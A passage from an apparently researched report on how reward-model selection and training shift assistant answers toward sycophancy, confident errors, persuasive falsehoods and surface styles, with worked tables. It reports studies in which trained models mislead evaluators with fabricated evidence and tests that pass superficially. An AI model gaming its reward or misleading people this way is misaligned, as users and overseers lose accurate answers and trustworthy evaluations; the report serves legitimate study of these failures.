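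This failure arose in training, not from reweighting a fixed base model's answers. It is relevant to tilting because KL-penalised training aims at the tilted distribution. The company's accounts do not show how closely its training matched that distribution, or whether best-of-N with the same combined reward would have had the same effect.

Most of the studies above would not detect this case. They test agreement on factual questions, for which a researcher can look up the right answer, but encouraging an angry user to send a cruel message is harmful without being false. The closest match is the feedback test by Sharma and colleagues, in which assistants judged arguments, poems and mathematical solutions, but it covers only praise or criticism of a text.

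### Does it matter if truth wins on most prompts?

The main objection to treating sycophancy as a serious problem for tilting is that reward models usually favour true answers. Shapira and colleagues found no positive reward gap on 60–70% of their prompts, even though every prompt put pressure on the assistant to agree. Three of the five models studied by Fein and colleagues usually ranked the correct answer highest, and best-of-N sampling with the Claude 2 reward model reduced two forms of sycophancy. If sycophantic answers earn lower reward on average, one might expect a stronger tilt to make them less common.

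That expectation can fail even when the gaps are equally large in both directions. Suppose a base model agrees with the user's false belief 20% of the time on every prompt. Agreement scores one point higher than correction on 35% of prompts and one point lower on the other 65%. All answers of the same kind to the same prompt get the same reward.

| Tilt strength λ | Agreement where it scores higher | Agreement where it scores lower | Agreement on all prompts |
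|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20.0% | 20.0% | 20.0% |
| 1 | 40.5% | 8.4% | 19.6% |
| 2 | 64.9% | 3.3% | 24.8% |
| 4 | 93.2% | 0.5% | 32.9% |

The average reward gap is −0.3, and a weak tilt reduces agreement slightly. A stronger tilt increases it, because agreement can fall by at most 20 percentage points on prompts where agreeing scores lower but can rise by up to 80 on the others. At λ = 1 the overall rate has barely changed, although agreement has doubled on more than a third of the prompts.

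As λ grows, the overall rate approaches 35%, the share of prompts on which agreement scores higher. A base model that started at 50% would therefore become less sycophantic under the same reward. This may help explain why selection reduced sycophancy when Sharma and colleagues started from a model instructed to be sycophantic. It is also consistent with Shapira and colleagues' comparison of an instruction-tuned model before and after reinforcement learning. The later version was more sycophantic across the full set of prompts, even though most prompts did not have a positive reward gap. But the researchers did not train either model, so other features of the training could account for the difference.

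The base model's rate of agreeing with false beliefs also varies across real prompts. The Claude 2 reward model favoured sycophancy most often on misconceptions that Claude 2 itself found plausible. A base model with similar knowledge would probably be unsure about the same claims and sometimes agree with them. A weak preference in the reward model changes the agreement rate most when that rate starts near 50%, so the reward model's errors may be concentrated on the prompts where they increase sycophancy most.

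A second objection is that these studies use only prompts chosen to invite sycophancy, while most everyday requests contain no false belief. This makes the problem less frequent but also harder to notice. If one prompt in twenty contained a false belief, the tilt at λ = 2 in the table would raise the rate of false agreement across all prompts by only about a quarter of a percentage point. On the 1.75% of prompts where agreement scored higher, the rate would more than triple. A developer could find those prompts by comparing the rewards for answers that agree with the false belief and answers that correct it, before averaging across prompts.

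## Do reward models favour confident errors over admitted uncertainty?

Most reward models that researchers have tested score a flat assertion above a hedged version of it, even when the assertion is false. These experiments measure a preference about wording, so they do not test whether reward models also favour invented facts over an honest "I don't know", which would be a different fault.

### Why base models produce plausible false details

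A language model can invent facts without being rewarded for it. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the chat model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong.

Their explanation starts from an easier task, which is deciding whether a given statement is valid. Take a test set in which half the statements are true ones from the training distribution and half are random false ones. Any language model can act as a classifier on this test if we count a statement as valid whenever the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible false statements. Kalai and colleagues prove that

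error rate of generated statements ≥ 2 × (error rate of the classifier) − |V|/|E| − δ.

Here |V| is the number of valid statements, and δ measures miscalibration, the difference between the model's output and the training distribution in the share of statements above the threshold. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a classifier can't tell a true birthday it hasn't seen from a false one, and a well-calibrated model will generate false ones.

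For arbitrary facts like these, the bound depends on how many appear only once in the training data. If s is the number of such facts divided by the number of training examples N, and each question has |E| wrong answers, then with at least 99% probability

error rate ≥ s − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ.

A birthday has 364 wrong answers, so if s is 20%, N is a billion and the model is perfectly calibrated, it gets at least 18.9% of birthdays wrong. The theorem assumes error-free training data, and the errors in real data would probably raise the rate.

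A model could avoid all these mistakes by always answering "I don't know", but it would then fit its training text badly. In the theorem's setting, the training text contains some share of "I don't know" answers to each question, and a model that fits the text well reproduces roughly that share. The theorem doesn't specify how large the share is in practice, but it is probably small for obscure facts, because people who don't know a stranger's birthday seldom write about it. The model's uncertainty may then show only when it is sampled repeatedly and gives different dates, each without hedging.

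### Exam grades and reward scores

Kalai and colleagues also argue that benchmarks help hallucinations persist through later training. Most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess can therefore gain a point but not lose one, so abstaining is never the best choice. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for admitting uncertainty. Developers who optimise for such benchmarks therefore favour models that guess.

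This claim is about scoring rules and doesn't carry over directly to reward models. If the exam grade were the reward, a wrong answer and an abstention would both score 0. Tilting would then make correct answers more likely and leave the relative odds of wrong answers and abstentions unchanged.

Guessing gains an advantage when the reward model can't distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Suppose a reward model predicts exam grades but gives correct and incorrect dates the same score. Its best prediction for any date is q, the chance that a date from the base model is correct, and its prediction for "I don't know" is 0. Tilting then multiplies the odds of giving a date, right or wrong, rather than "I don't know" by exp(λq). With q = 0.3 and λ = 4, that factor is 3.3.

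Kalai and colleagues propose a scoring rule that reverses this incentive. The model is told to answer only if its confidence exceeds a threshold t, and it loses t/(1 − t) points for a mistake. At t = 0.9, a mistake loses nine points and the same uninformed guess has an expected score of 0.3 − 0.7 × 9 = −6, so a tilt towards predicted grades would strongly favour abstention.

Most reward models learn from comparisons between answers rather than from exam grades, so only testing the reward models directly can show whether they penalise uncertainty.

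### Hedging lowers the score of right and wrong answers

Fein and colleagues ran such a test on the five reward models and four benchmarks that they used to study sycophancy. They started from the ranking that a reward model with some competence at a task should produce:

correct and direct ≥ correct but hedged ≥ wrong but hedged ≥ wrong and direct.

A hedge should slightly lower the reward for a correct answer and somewhat raise the reward for a wrong one. The hedged versions replaced "The answer is …" with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is …" and kept the question and answer the same.

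The table shows how often each reward model scored a wrong answer higher with the hedge than without it. The desired result is 100%, and a model whose scores didn't depend on hedging would stay near 50%.

| Reward model | PlausibleQA | MMLU | BigBench | GSM8K-MC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 23.9% | 6.1% | 16.8% | 3.3% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 8.3% | 2.4% | 10.0% | 0.7% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 6.0% | 2.9% | 10.3% | 1.8% |
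| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 62.6% | 28.3% | 8.5% | 5.6% |
| DeBERTa | 31.2% | 37.6% | 38.9% | 26.7% |

All five models favoured the direct wrong answer overall. The only exception among the twenty results was AllenAI-Llama-8B on PlausibleQA, where it usually scored the hedged version higher. DeBERTa had the mildest preference for directness on three of the four benchmarks. The three Skywork models, which share a training recipe, had the strongest preferences.

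The penalty for hedging often outweighed correctness. When only the correct answer was hedged, the reward models' accuracy fell by an average of 22.6 percentage points, ranging from 9.4 for DeBERTa to 30.6 for Skywork-Qwen-0.6B. On the school mathematics questions, a hedged correct answer scored higher than direct wrong answers only 25% to 47% of the time, depending on the model.

Preferring a direct answer may be reasonable if the reward model can identify that answer as correct. Fein and colleagues checked this by comparing direct and hedged versions of the correct answer, separating questions that the reward model had ranked correctly from those it had not. On mathematics, Skywork-Qwen-8B preferred the direct version 100.0% of the time in the first group and 99.7% in the second, so its preference barely depended on whether it could identify the correct answer. On PlausibleQA, however,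 AllenAI-Llama-8B's preference for the direct version fell from 84.6% in the first group to 23.5% in the second. A reward model can therefore learn to treat hedges sensibly, at least on some kinds of question.

All of this evidence comes from adding one fixed hedge to a bare answer. That hedge gives no reason for the doubt. A natural one might explain that two sources give different dates, and raters might value the explanation. Fein and colleagues ran one test on ordinary answers, but it measured the effect of removing the reward model's uncertainty penalty, not the original penalty. Their percentages also don't show the size of the reward gaps, so they are more informative about best-of-N than about a tilt at a particular λ.

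### Stated confidence scores

A model can also express confidence as a number. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) tested whether reward models respond to such numbers. They took pairs of preferred and rejected answers from the benchmark RewardBench and added a line such as "Confidence: 9" to each answer. They chose the numbers at random, from 7 to 10 for high confidence and from 0 to 3 for low confidence, so they carried no information about quality. Before each question, they added an instruction to give a confidence rating so that the line would look like part of the task.

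When Leng and colleagues compared two copies of the same answer that differed only in their stated confidence rating, the reward models consistently gave the high-confidence copy a higher score. This happened for both preferred and rejected answers. When the rejected answer had a high rating and the preferred answer a low one, the models scored the rejected answer higher much more often than they had without ratings. All the reward models tested showed the bias, though its strength varied, and it weakened when the researchers removed the instruction asking for a rating.

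A rejected answer in RewardBench is not always false, because the benchmark includes general chat requests, such as how to clean a car thoroughly. The instruction also asked about confidence in the answer's "accuracy or helpfulness". A reward model could reasonably penalise a low confidence rating on a good answer, because the two don't match. The result for rejected answers is harder to defend, because a low rating on a bad answer is at least accurate.

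Fein and colleagues found that some reward models favour particular numbers on a rating scale, so they expressed confidence with the words "low", "medium" and "high" instead. For each correct answer, they recorded which word earned the highest reward and whether the reward model had ranked that answer first. In a well-calibrated reward model, these would be strongly correlated. The correlations ranged from 0.001 for DeBERTa to 0.35 for Skywork-Llama-8B, so the confidence level that earned the highest reward was at best weakly related to whether the model had ranked the correct answer first.

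### How a small penalty for hedging affects tilting

Suppose a user asks when a village railway station closed. The reward model cannot check the year, but it takes 0.5 points off any hedged answer. At tilt strength λ, the odds of a direct answer over a hedged one rise by a factor of exp(0.5λ). At λ = 4 the factor is e², or about 7.4, whether the direct answer is true or false.

In the table below, the base model hedges 60% of the time, and 30% of its answers are correct whether or not it hedges.

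| Tilt strength λ | Direct, correct | Direct, wrong | Hedged, correct | Hedged, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0% | 28.0% | 18.0% | 42.0% |
| 1 | 15.7% | 36.7% | 14.3% | 33.3% |
| 2 | 19.3% | 45.1% | 10.7% | 24.9% |
| 4 | 24.9% | 58.2% | 5.1% | 11.8% |

Confident errors rise from 28% to 58% of answers, while accuracy stays at 30%. A developer who measured only accuracy would see no change, but users would get far fewer warnings that the year might be wrong.

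Confident errors can become more common even if the reward model scores correct answers higher. Suppose correct answers earn an extra 0.3 points. At λ = 4, accuracy rises from 30% to 59%, but confident errors also rise, from 28% to 34%. They fall below 28% only when λ exceeds about 5.6. Because the bonus for being correct is smaller than the penalty for hedging, a hedged correct answer scores below a direct wrong one, as it often did in the mathematics test.

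If every direct answer scores above every hedged one, best-of-4 returns a direct answer unless all four draws are hedged. The share of direct answers then rises from 40% to 87%, no matter how small the penalty for hedging is.

If the base model already answered directly 99% of the time, a tilt at λ = 4 could raise that share to at most 99.9%. The user would still receive many confident errors, but the base model would have made nearly all of them without the tilt.

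### Do trained models become more confident?

Leng and colleagues found that instruction-tuned models gave a wide range of confidence ratings on a commonsense question set, while versions that had also undergone preference training gave mostly high ratings.

Their training experiments tested the reward's role more directly. Starting from an instruction-tuned Llama3-8B, they trained one model on ordinary prompts and another on a set in which a quarter of the single-turn prompts asked for a confidence rating. Both runs used the same uncorrected reward model, but it regularly scored responses with confidence ratings only in the second run. They then measured expected calibration error, the average gap between a model's stated confidence and its accuracy, where 0 is perfect.

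On the commonsense questions, the second model was slightly more accurate than the first (77.5% against 76.4%) but had a higher calibration error (0.22 against 0.17). Its ratings also barely separated right answers from wrong ones. A randomly chosen correct answer had a higher rating than a randomly chosen wrong one about 51% of the time, counting ties as half, compared with 58% for the first model. Across six data sets and two prompting methods, the second model had the higher calibration error in nine of twelve comparisons.

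The evidence on ordinary preference training is less clear. Leng and colleagues describe it as making calibration worse, but for Llama3-8B it lowered the calibration error in nine of the twelve comparisons. This is partly because the model became more accurate, which narrows the gap between an overconfident model's confidence and its accuracy. Calibration error can therefore fall even when the model states more confidence than before.

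Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, found that ordinary training left both stated confidence and accuracy at the starting model's level. They trained the instruction-tuned Llama-3.2-3B against Skywork-Llama-8B, the reward model that almost never favoured hedged wrong answers on mathematics. The target of this training corresponds to λ = 50, although the 600 training steps may have stopped well short of it.

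The model's confidence rose only when Lamparth and colleagues added a penalty for long answers. The answers became shorter, as intended, but the model also became more confident and less accurate on the open-ended factual questions in TriviaQA. Its accuracy on the multiple-choice benchmark MMLU did not change. The researchers think the length penalty redirected optimisation towards confidence, another feature associated with high reward. The penalty may also have discouraged hedging directly, because qualifications take extra words.

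Confidence did not change in the run without a length penalty, so we shouldn't assume that a bias found in template tests will appear in a model's own answers. The starting model may have hedged too rarely for the reward model's penalty for hedging to matter, or its natural hedges may have lowered the reward less than the fixed phrase did. Neither study sampled from a reward-tilted distribution with the base model's weights unchanged, so they show what training did in particular runs and only suggest what tilting would do.

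### Confidence is different from fabrication

In the earlier example, a user asks for a court ruling on dog bites. The assistant might state an invented case as fact, give the same case with a warning that it may be wrong, or admit that it doesn't know one. The tests by Fein and colleagues and by Leng and colleagues vary the expressed confidence and keep the content fixed, so they are relevant to the choice between the first two answers. A preference for invented details over abstention would affect the choice between either of those answers and the third.

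A reward model could score invented answers above honest admissions without penalising hedging, or the reverse. Suppose the confident invention scores 0, the hedged invention −0.5 and the admission −2. At λ = 4, tilting multiplies the odds of the confident invention over the admission by e⁸, or about 3,000. Removing the penalty for hedging would make the two inventions score equally, but both would keep that advantage over the admission. Conversely, a reward model could penalise hedges and still score an honest admission above any answer it flagged as possibly invented.

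Lamparth and colleagues' observed drop in TriviaQA accuracy doesn't settle the question either, because a wrong answer may be misremembered rather than invented. A cleaner test would ask about people or court cases that don't exist, so that any specific answer must be a fabrication. Researchers could count the fabrications and admissions of uncertainty among a base model's ordinary answers to these questions, before and after selection.

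Interpreting the best-of-4 result requires knowing how often the base model admits ignorance before selection. If it does so in only 1% of answers, a batch of four contains an admission just 3.9% of the time. Best-of-4 would then return fabrications in at least 96% of cases, even if the reward model always scored honest admissions highest.

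## Does selecting for persuasiveness also select falsehoods?

In a large experiment on political persuasion, selecting the most persuasive replies made some models' claims slightly less accurate, although the false claims did not seem to be what persuaded people. The reward in that experiment was built to predict changes of opinion, whereas most reward models predict approval. The evidence that those models promote convincing errors comes mainly from studies of training rather than selection.

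### Choosing replies by predicted belief change

In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), language models argued for assigned positions on 707 political issues in text conversations with UK adults. Participants rated their support for a position from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. The persuasive effect is the difference in final support, in percentage points, between these participants and a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

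To build the reward model, the researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on 56,283 earlier conversations. The model used a partial conversation to predict how far the participant's opinion would have moved by the end, and its score did not measure accuracy. After each message from a participant, the base model wrote 12 candidate replies, or 20 in a later study, and the participant saw only the highest-scoring one.

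This is best-of-N repeated at every turn. Each selection can make a reply at most N times as common as in the base model, and these increases multiply across turns. With 12 candidates per turn, a line of argument that needs two particular replies in a row could become up to 144 times as common.

The main base models were the 8-billion- and 405-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1, which the researchers had tuned for general conversation. They also fine-tuned copies of these tuned models on about 9,300 especially persuasive dialogues. The other base models were GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and Grok-3, which their developers had trained as assistants. The researchers instructed all the models to persuade.

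GPT-4o counted the checkable claims in each conversation, and a version of GPT-4o with web search rated their accuracy from 0 to 100, with scores above 50 counted as accurate. On a sample of messages, these ratings correlated at 0.84 with those of professional fact-checkers. Each participant was randomly assigned a chatbot version to talk to, so the table shows the causal effects of reranking and fine-tuning, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

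| Method and base models | Persuasive effect (points) | Claims per conversation | Share of claims that were accurate (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reranking 12 replies, chat-tuned | +2.32 (1.89 to 2.75) | +1.15 (1.00 to 1.31) | −2.22 (−3.13 to −1.31) |
| Reranking 12 replies, developer-trained | −0.08 (−1.05 to 0.88) | +0.11 (−0.35 to 0.58) | −1.20 (−3.19 to 0.79) |
| Reranking 20 replies, developer-trained | +0.80 (0.33 to 1.26) | +0.32 (−0.01 to 0.65) | −0.30 (−1.08 to 0.47) |
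| Fine-tuning on persuasive dialogues, chat-tuned | +0.26 (−0.17 to 0.69) | +0.42 (0.26 to 0.58) | +4.89 (3.99 to 5.80) |

For the chat-tuned models, reranking increased persuasion by almost a third from a baseline of 7.3 points. Accuracy fell only slightly, but the number of false claims rose by more than the drop in accuracy alone would produce. Suppose a conversation without reranking contains 5.6 claims, the average across the experiments, and 25% of them are false, roughly the rate for these models. Reranking would raise the number of false claims from 1.4 to about 1.8, or by 31%. Two-thirds of that increase would come from making more claims.

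Reranking had less effect on the developer-trained models. With 20 candidates, it made them somewhat more persuasive, and any loss of accuracy was probably no more than about one percentage point. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that these models write more consistent replies, so the reward model has less variation to select from.

### Why persuasive replies might be less accurate

Selecting for persuasiveness may also select falsehoods because information persuades people, and models make more mistakes when they include more of it. Hackenburg and colleagues compared eight prompts that asked for different styles of persuasion. The most effective prompt, which told the model to focus on facts and evidence, was 27% more persuasive than a plain instruction to persuade. Across prompts, each additional claim was associated with about 0.30 points more persuasion.

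The same prompt made the most persuasive models less accurate. With it, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation, compared with fewer than 10 with the other prompts, and the share of accurate claims fell from 78% to 62%. This may be because a model that has to keep producing facts runs out of facts it can state reliably.

A later experiment also supports the link between quantity and persuasion. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI models with elite competitive debaters. The debaters' replies averaged 54 words and the models' 294. When the researchers limited an AI model to human reply length and writing speed, its lead over coached debaters fell from 4.1 points to zero. This comparison measured persuasion, so it does not show that the longer replies were less accurate.

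However, the number of claims explains only a small part of reranking's effect on persuasion. Reranking added 1.15 claims per conversation, which at 0.30 points each would increase persuasion by 0.35 points, but the actual increase was 2.32 points. Unless each claim added far more persuasion in these conversations than in the comparison of prompts, the reward model was mostly selecting for something else. Part of the fall in accuracy may therefore also have another cause.

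Fine-tuning increased both the number of claims the Llama models made and the accuracy of those claims, so making more claims need not reduce accuracy. The training dialogues came only from the more persuasive models in an earlier study. One of these was GPT-4o, whose claims in that study were accurate 85% of the time, so the Llama models may have learned from more accurate examples.

Accuracy fell more when the researchers selected across models and prompts as well as replies. They used machine learning to find the 500 conversations predicted to be most persuasive based on their model, prompt and other settings. These conversations contained an average of 22.5 claims, of which 30.0% were inaccurate, compared with 5.6 claims and 16.0% in the average condition. This works out to nearly seven inaccurate claims per conversation instead of about one. Much of the difference probably comes from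 the choice of model and prompt, so it doesn't show how reranking would affect a single base model.

### Did false claims do the persuading?

Falsehoods could become more common because they persuade people, or because they tend to appear in replies that are persuasive for other reasons. Hackenburg and colleagues favour the second explanation. In one test, they told the larger Llama model to use fabricated information. Compared with the ordinary prompt for facts and evidence, this raised the share of inaccurate claims by 2.51 points but did not increase persuasion (estimated change −0.73 points, 95% interval −1.74 to 0.28).

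This test is weak because the instruction had so little effect on accuracy. In a conversation with ten claims, it would add only a quarter of a false claim on average. Even if false claims were highly persuasive, the effect of so small an increase on persuasion would be hard to detect.

The researchers also compared average persuasion across all their experimental conditions, controlling for the total number of claims. Conditions with more inaccurate claims were not significantly more persuasive in any of the four data sets. In the third study, an extra accurate claim was associated with 0.31 points more persuasion, and an extra inaccurate claim with only 0.01 points more. But the researchers didn't vary the number of errors independently, and conditions with more errors differed in other ways. In the first study, for example, the smallest models were both inaccurate and unpersuasive, perhaps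 because they wrote poor arguments generally.

The simplest reading is that the reward model gave high scores to certain kinds of reply but could not distinguish true claims from false ones within them. False claims would then become more common in the same way as harmful content that happens to appear in well-written answers.

The experiment differs from the vaccine example, in which the falsehood itself had the highest reward. It used political opinions, and a model can usually find true facts to support either side. Far fewer true facts support the argument that vaccines are more dangerous than measles, so selecting for persuasiveness might depend more on false claims there, but this experiment can't show whether it would.

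### Training on approval

People can like an answer that does not change their minds, and most users do not ask an assistant to persuade them. Still, one comparison suggests that general training can affect both persuasiveness and accuracy. Hackenburg and colleagues found that the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was 3.50 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, and that the share of its claims that were accurate was 12.53 points lower. They attribute the difference to post-training (the training that follows pretraining), but OpenAI's methods are not public, so approval rewards may or may not be the cause.

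*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested this kind of training more directly. The researchers trained models of about 7 billion parameters with reinforcement learning, then measured how often people mistook wrong outputs for correct ones. One task used QuALITY, a reading-comprehension data set. The model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Evaluators could consult the passage and had three minutes to decide which answer was right. The other task used APPS, a set of programming problems. Evaluators had ten minutes to judge a program and could run their own tests. In both tasks, evaluators earned more for correct judgments.

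Wen and colleagues mainly measured the false-positive rate, the share of wrong outputs that evaluators accepted as correct. They calculated it on questions the model got wrong both before and after training, so a change in the model's accuracy could not affect the comparison. Correctness barely improved on either task, but the false-positive rate rose by 24.1 percentage points on QuALITY, from 41.0% to 65.1%, and by 18.3 points on APPS.

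The QuALITY result above used a reward model trained on human judgments of similar answers and arguments. Those raters had no time limit, but this did not prevent the problem. A second reward model, trained on data from Chatbot Arena, a website where users enter prompts and compare two chatbots' answers, had almost the same effect, raising the false-positive rate from 46.7% to 70.2%. This second result is the most relevant to ordinary approval rewards.

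The APPS reward came from test results, not a preference model. A program earned one point if it passed the two simplest tests in the data set and nothing otherwise. Wen and colleagues chose this reward to imitate their evaluators, who had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program in a pilot study. The APPS result therefore shows the danger of rewarding programs for passing a superficial check.

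The evaluators' feedback helped explain why they had been wrong. After training, the question-answering model supported wrong answers with selective or fabricated evidence and subtly flawed reasoning. The programming model wrote code that was harder to read and could pass the evaluators' tests even when it was partly wrong. People with more time would probably catch more of these errors, and results from such small models may not hold for much more capable ones.

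### Competing for customers, voters and readers

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) studied models that compete for an audience. Qwen3-8B and an instruction-tuned Llama-3.1-8B wrote sales pitches, election messages and social media posts. GPT-4o-mini, playing 20 people, chose between two messages written from the same source material. El and Zou then fine-tuned each model on the messages that the majority preferred. GPT-4o checked new messages for misrepresented products or disinformation. The writing models had explicit instructions to be truthful.

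In the table, the gain in popularity is the trained model's win rate against its original version minus 50 percentage points.

| Task and model | Gain in popularity | False or misleading before | False or misleading after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | +0.08 | 0.91% | 1.43% |
| Sales, Llama | +6.26 | 2.28% | 2.41% |
| Elections, Qwen | +2.41 | 5.70% | 6.97% |
| Elections, Llama | +4.16 | 5.08% | 6.41% |
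| Social media, Qwen | +5.44 | 1.66% | 3.97% |
| Social media, Llama | +2.82 | 7.78% | 6.64% |

Falsehood became more common in five of the six cases, but the numbers are small. If each of the 1,024 items in a test set produced one message, Qwen's misleading sales pitches increased from about 9 to 15, which could easily be chance. By a rough calculation, only Qwen's increase in social media disinformation, from about 17 posts to 41, is clearly larger than chance would produce.

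A second training method also taught the models to predict the audience's comments. With this method, the share of Qwen's social media posts containing disinformation rose from 1.66% to 4.79%, an increase of 188.6%. Llama's disinformation on social media fell under both methods, even though its posts became more popular. Under the first method, Qwen's sales pitches contained more misrepresentation but produced almost no gain in sales. Popularity and falsehood therefore do not always rise together, and whether falsehood increases depends on what the base model writes and what the audience likes.

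### From training to reweighting

The reranking experiment applies directly to best-of-N because it left the base models' weights unchanged. Applying the other results to a tilted sampler requires some assumptions.

Before any reinforcement learning, evaluators already accepted 41.0% of the wrong answers from Wen and colleagues' starting model, so a tilt had plenty of convincing errors to promote. Suppose that each wrong answer either convinces evaluators or doesn't, and that the reward model scores the convincing ones one point higher. A tilt at λ = 1 would then raise the convincing share of wrong answers from 41.0% to 65.4%, almost exactly the level that Wen and colleagues observed after training. Best-of-2 would reach 65.2% on questions where both draws were wrong, if the reward model always ranked a convincing answer first. Reweighting could therefore produce an increase of this size,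 although a real reward model might separate the two kinds of answer less well.

Training can also do more than reweight the base model's existing outputs. Because all prompts share the same weights, a tactic rewarded on one question can spread to questions where the base model would almost never have used it. Best-of-N would still rarely return a fabricated quotation on such a question, but a trained model could produce them regularly.

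In El and Zou's experiments, disinformation in Qwen's social media posts was 2.4 times as common after fine-tuning on the better of two messages. Best-of-2 selection can at most double the rate, so training may have added disinformation that selection alone could not have produced. But there were so few posts that the excess could be chance.

A variant of the experiment by Wen and colleagues could show how much of their effect carries over to selection. Researchers would draw several answers from the original question-answering model, select one with the Chatbot Arena reward model and show it to evaluators under the same time limit. Any increase in the false-positive rate would then come from selection alone.

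## Which harms do reward models catch, and which pass in an approved style?

Reward models usually score a refusal above an answer that complies with a dangerous request. They detect factual errors less reliably, and a list or some jargon can raise an answer's score without making it better. A well-presented answer with a small error can therefore score higher than a plain correct one. The tests below do not show this happening with severely harmful content.

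### Refusals and factual errors

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) tested reward models on 450 prompts related to harmful uses, such as a request for a guide to building a homemade tattoo gun. Each prompt came with one refusal and three answers that complied. A reward model passed a prompt if it scored the refusal highest, which random scoring would do 25% of the time. The 21 leading models in the paper passed between 88.1% and 96.9% of the prompts.

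The same 21 models all scored lower on factual errors than on safety. In this part of the benchmark, each model had to pick one accurate answer over three inaccurate ones, and they did so 67.4% to 87.2% of the time. The errors were often deep in the text. One answer about cricket invented a "bat-smacking bonus". The prompts differ from the safety prompts, so the comparison is rough, but it fits the idea that a subtle error lowers an answer's reward less than open compliance with a dangerous request does.

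Detecting dangerous compliance and detecting errors also seem to be partly separate skills. Malik and colleagues trained reward models from five starting models of 7 or 8 billion parameters, using two sets of preference data. With all five starting models, training on the Skywork data instead of the Tulu data raised safety scores by 5 to 9 percentage points and lowered factuality scores by 8 to 13 points. Training on both sets recovered most or all of the lost factuality, so developers do not have to choose between the two skills. But a high safety score is weak evidence that a reward model will handle persuasive falsehoods well.

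### What the safety scores leave out

The correct answer to every safety item in RewardBench 2 is a refusal. A reward model that scored any refusal above any other answer would get full marks on these items, even though it would also reward refusing to explain how to sharpen a kitchen knife. According to *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024), the original RewardBench included both requests that a model should refuse and requests that it should not.

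Slurs and threats are a different problem, because a model can produce them in reply to a harmless question. This test would not include the insulting answer in the vaccine example, since a parent asking about measles has made no dangerous request. RewardBench 2 gives each reward model a single safety score and does not report abusive language separately. A reward model that penalises dangerous instructions probably also penalises insults, but the safety score is only indirect evidence of that.

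Judging how well an answer avoids harm also often takes more than checking whether it refuses. Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *RMB*, point out that a request about violent crime should get a firm refusal, while a message about self-harm also calls for care. Their benchmark has 1,021 prompts that try to elicit harmful answers, in 12 categories. GPT-4 graded the answers on a five-point scale. Some comparisons pair two harmless answers, one of which handles the request better.

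Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, an older relative of the Skywork models discussed earlier, passed 93.3% of the RewardBench 2 safety items but chose the better answer in only 75.9% of pairs on the harmlessness part of RMB. When it had to rank the best answer above two or more worse ones, it succeeded 60.3% of the time. Some of these failures are disagreements over close calls, since GPT-4's labels matched human judgments on only 78.0% of a sample of harmlessness pairs. The reward models tested on RMB all date from 2024 or earlier, so newer ones may do better.

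Even an accurate safety score is not enough to predict the rate of harm after tilting, because that rate also depends on the base model, as it does for sycophancy. If a reward model scored a compliant answer highest on 3.3% of dangerous requests, a very strong tilt would lower the compliance rate of a base model that complied half the time, but it could more than triple the rate of one that complied only 1% of the time. Best-of-N can select a refusal only if the base model produces one. If the base model refuses 1% of the time, only 15% of best-of-16 batches contain a refusal.

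Malik and colleagues tested whether reward models' benchmark scores predict their best-of-N results. They used 113 reward models to choose among 16 answers from an instruction-tuned model, and the reward models' average benchmark scores had a correlation of 0.87 with the performance of the selected answers. The seven tasks covered mathematics, coding, factual questions, reasoning and following instructions. None measured harm, so the result does not show that a better safety score leads to safer selection.

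### Surface cues in the benchmark

A reward model could pass many safety items by recognising what a refusal looks like. In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) searched RewardBench 2 for surface patterns that separate preferred answers from rejected ones. They had a language model propose patterns that a computer could check, such as "more than three bullet points", and kept those whose association with the labels held up in a second portion of the data.

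The table shows some of the patterns they found. The odds ratio is the odds that an answer with the pattern has the given label, divided by the odds for an answer without the pattern.

| Part of RewardBench 2 | Pattern | Label | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | Refusal phrase in reply to a request for personal information | Preferred | 161 |
| Safety | Apologetic words, such as "sorry" | Preferred | 25.5 |
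| Safety | Numerals | Rejected | 2.4 |
| Mathematics | "Let me help you solve this step by step" | Preferred | 22.7 |
| Factuality | Markdown section headers | Preferred | 2.8 |
| Focus | More than 300 words | Rejected | 6.4 |
| Focus | More than three bullet points | Rejected | 6.1 |

In the safety items, 89% of answers with apologetic words were the preferred ones. Given the odds ratio, this implies that about 24% of answers without such words were preferred. In the factuality items, 47% of answers with headers were preferred, compared with about 24% of those without.

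These patterns describe the benchmark's labels, and reward models may not rely on them. Ravuru and Srivastava did not test any reward models, but they did test two classifiers on a task about whether one sentence contradicts another. One word pattern in that task had an odds ratio of 10, yet removing it had no statistically reliable effect on either classifier.

Apologies are a normal part of refusing, which helps explain why they predict the preferred answer. But a reward model may have learned to reward the apology itself. It could then give a high score to an answer that begins "I'm so sorry you're going through this" and goes on to give dangerous instructions. To test this, a researcher could add apologies to compliant answers, remove them from refusals, and score all the answers again.

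The focus items give some evidence that reward models do not simply favour style. They test whether a model picks the answer to the user's actual question over three that answer slightly different ones. Long, bulleted answers are usually the wrong choice in these items, yet the 21 leading models passed 80.5% to 98.4% of them. A model that relied mainly on length and bullet points could not have done so well, which suggests that an approved style does not usually make up for a serious enough fault.

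### Lists, length, jargon and vagueness

To measure the effect of style by itself, Bharadwaj and colleagues used the same kind of edited pairs as in their sycophancy test. They studied four features of style:

- Length means adding words without adding useful information.
- Structure means turning ordinary prose into a list.
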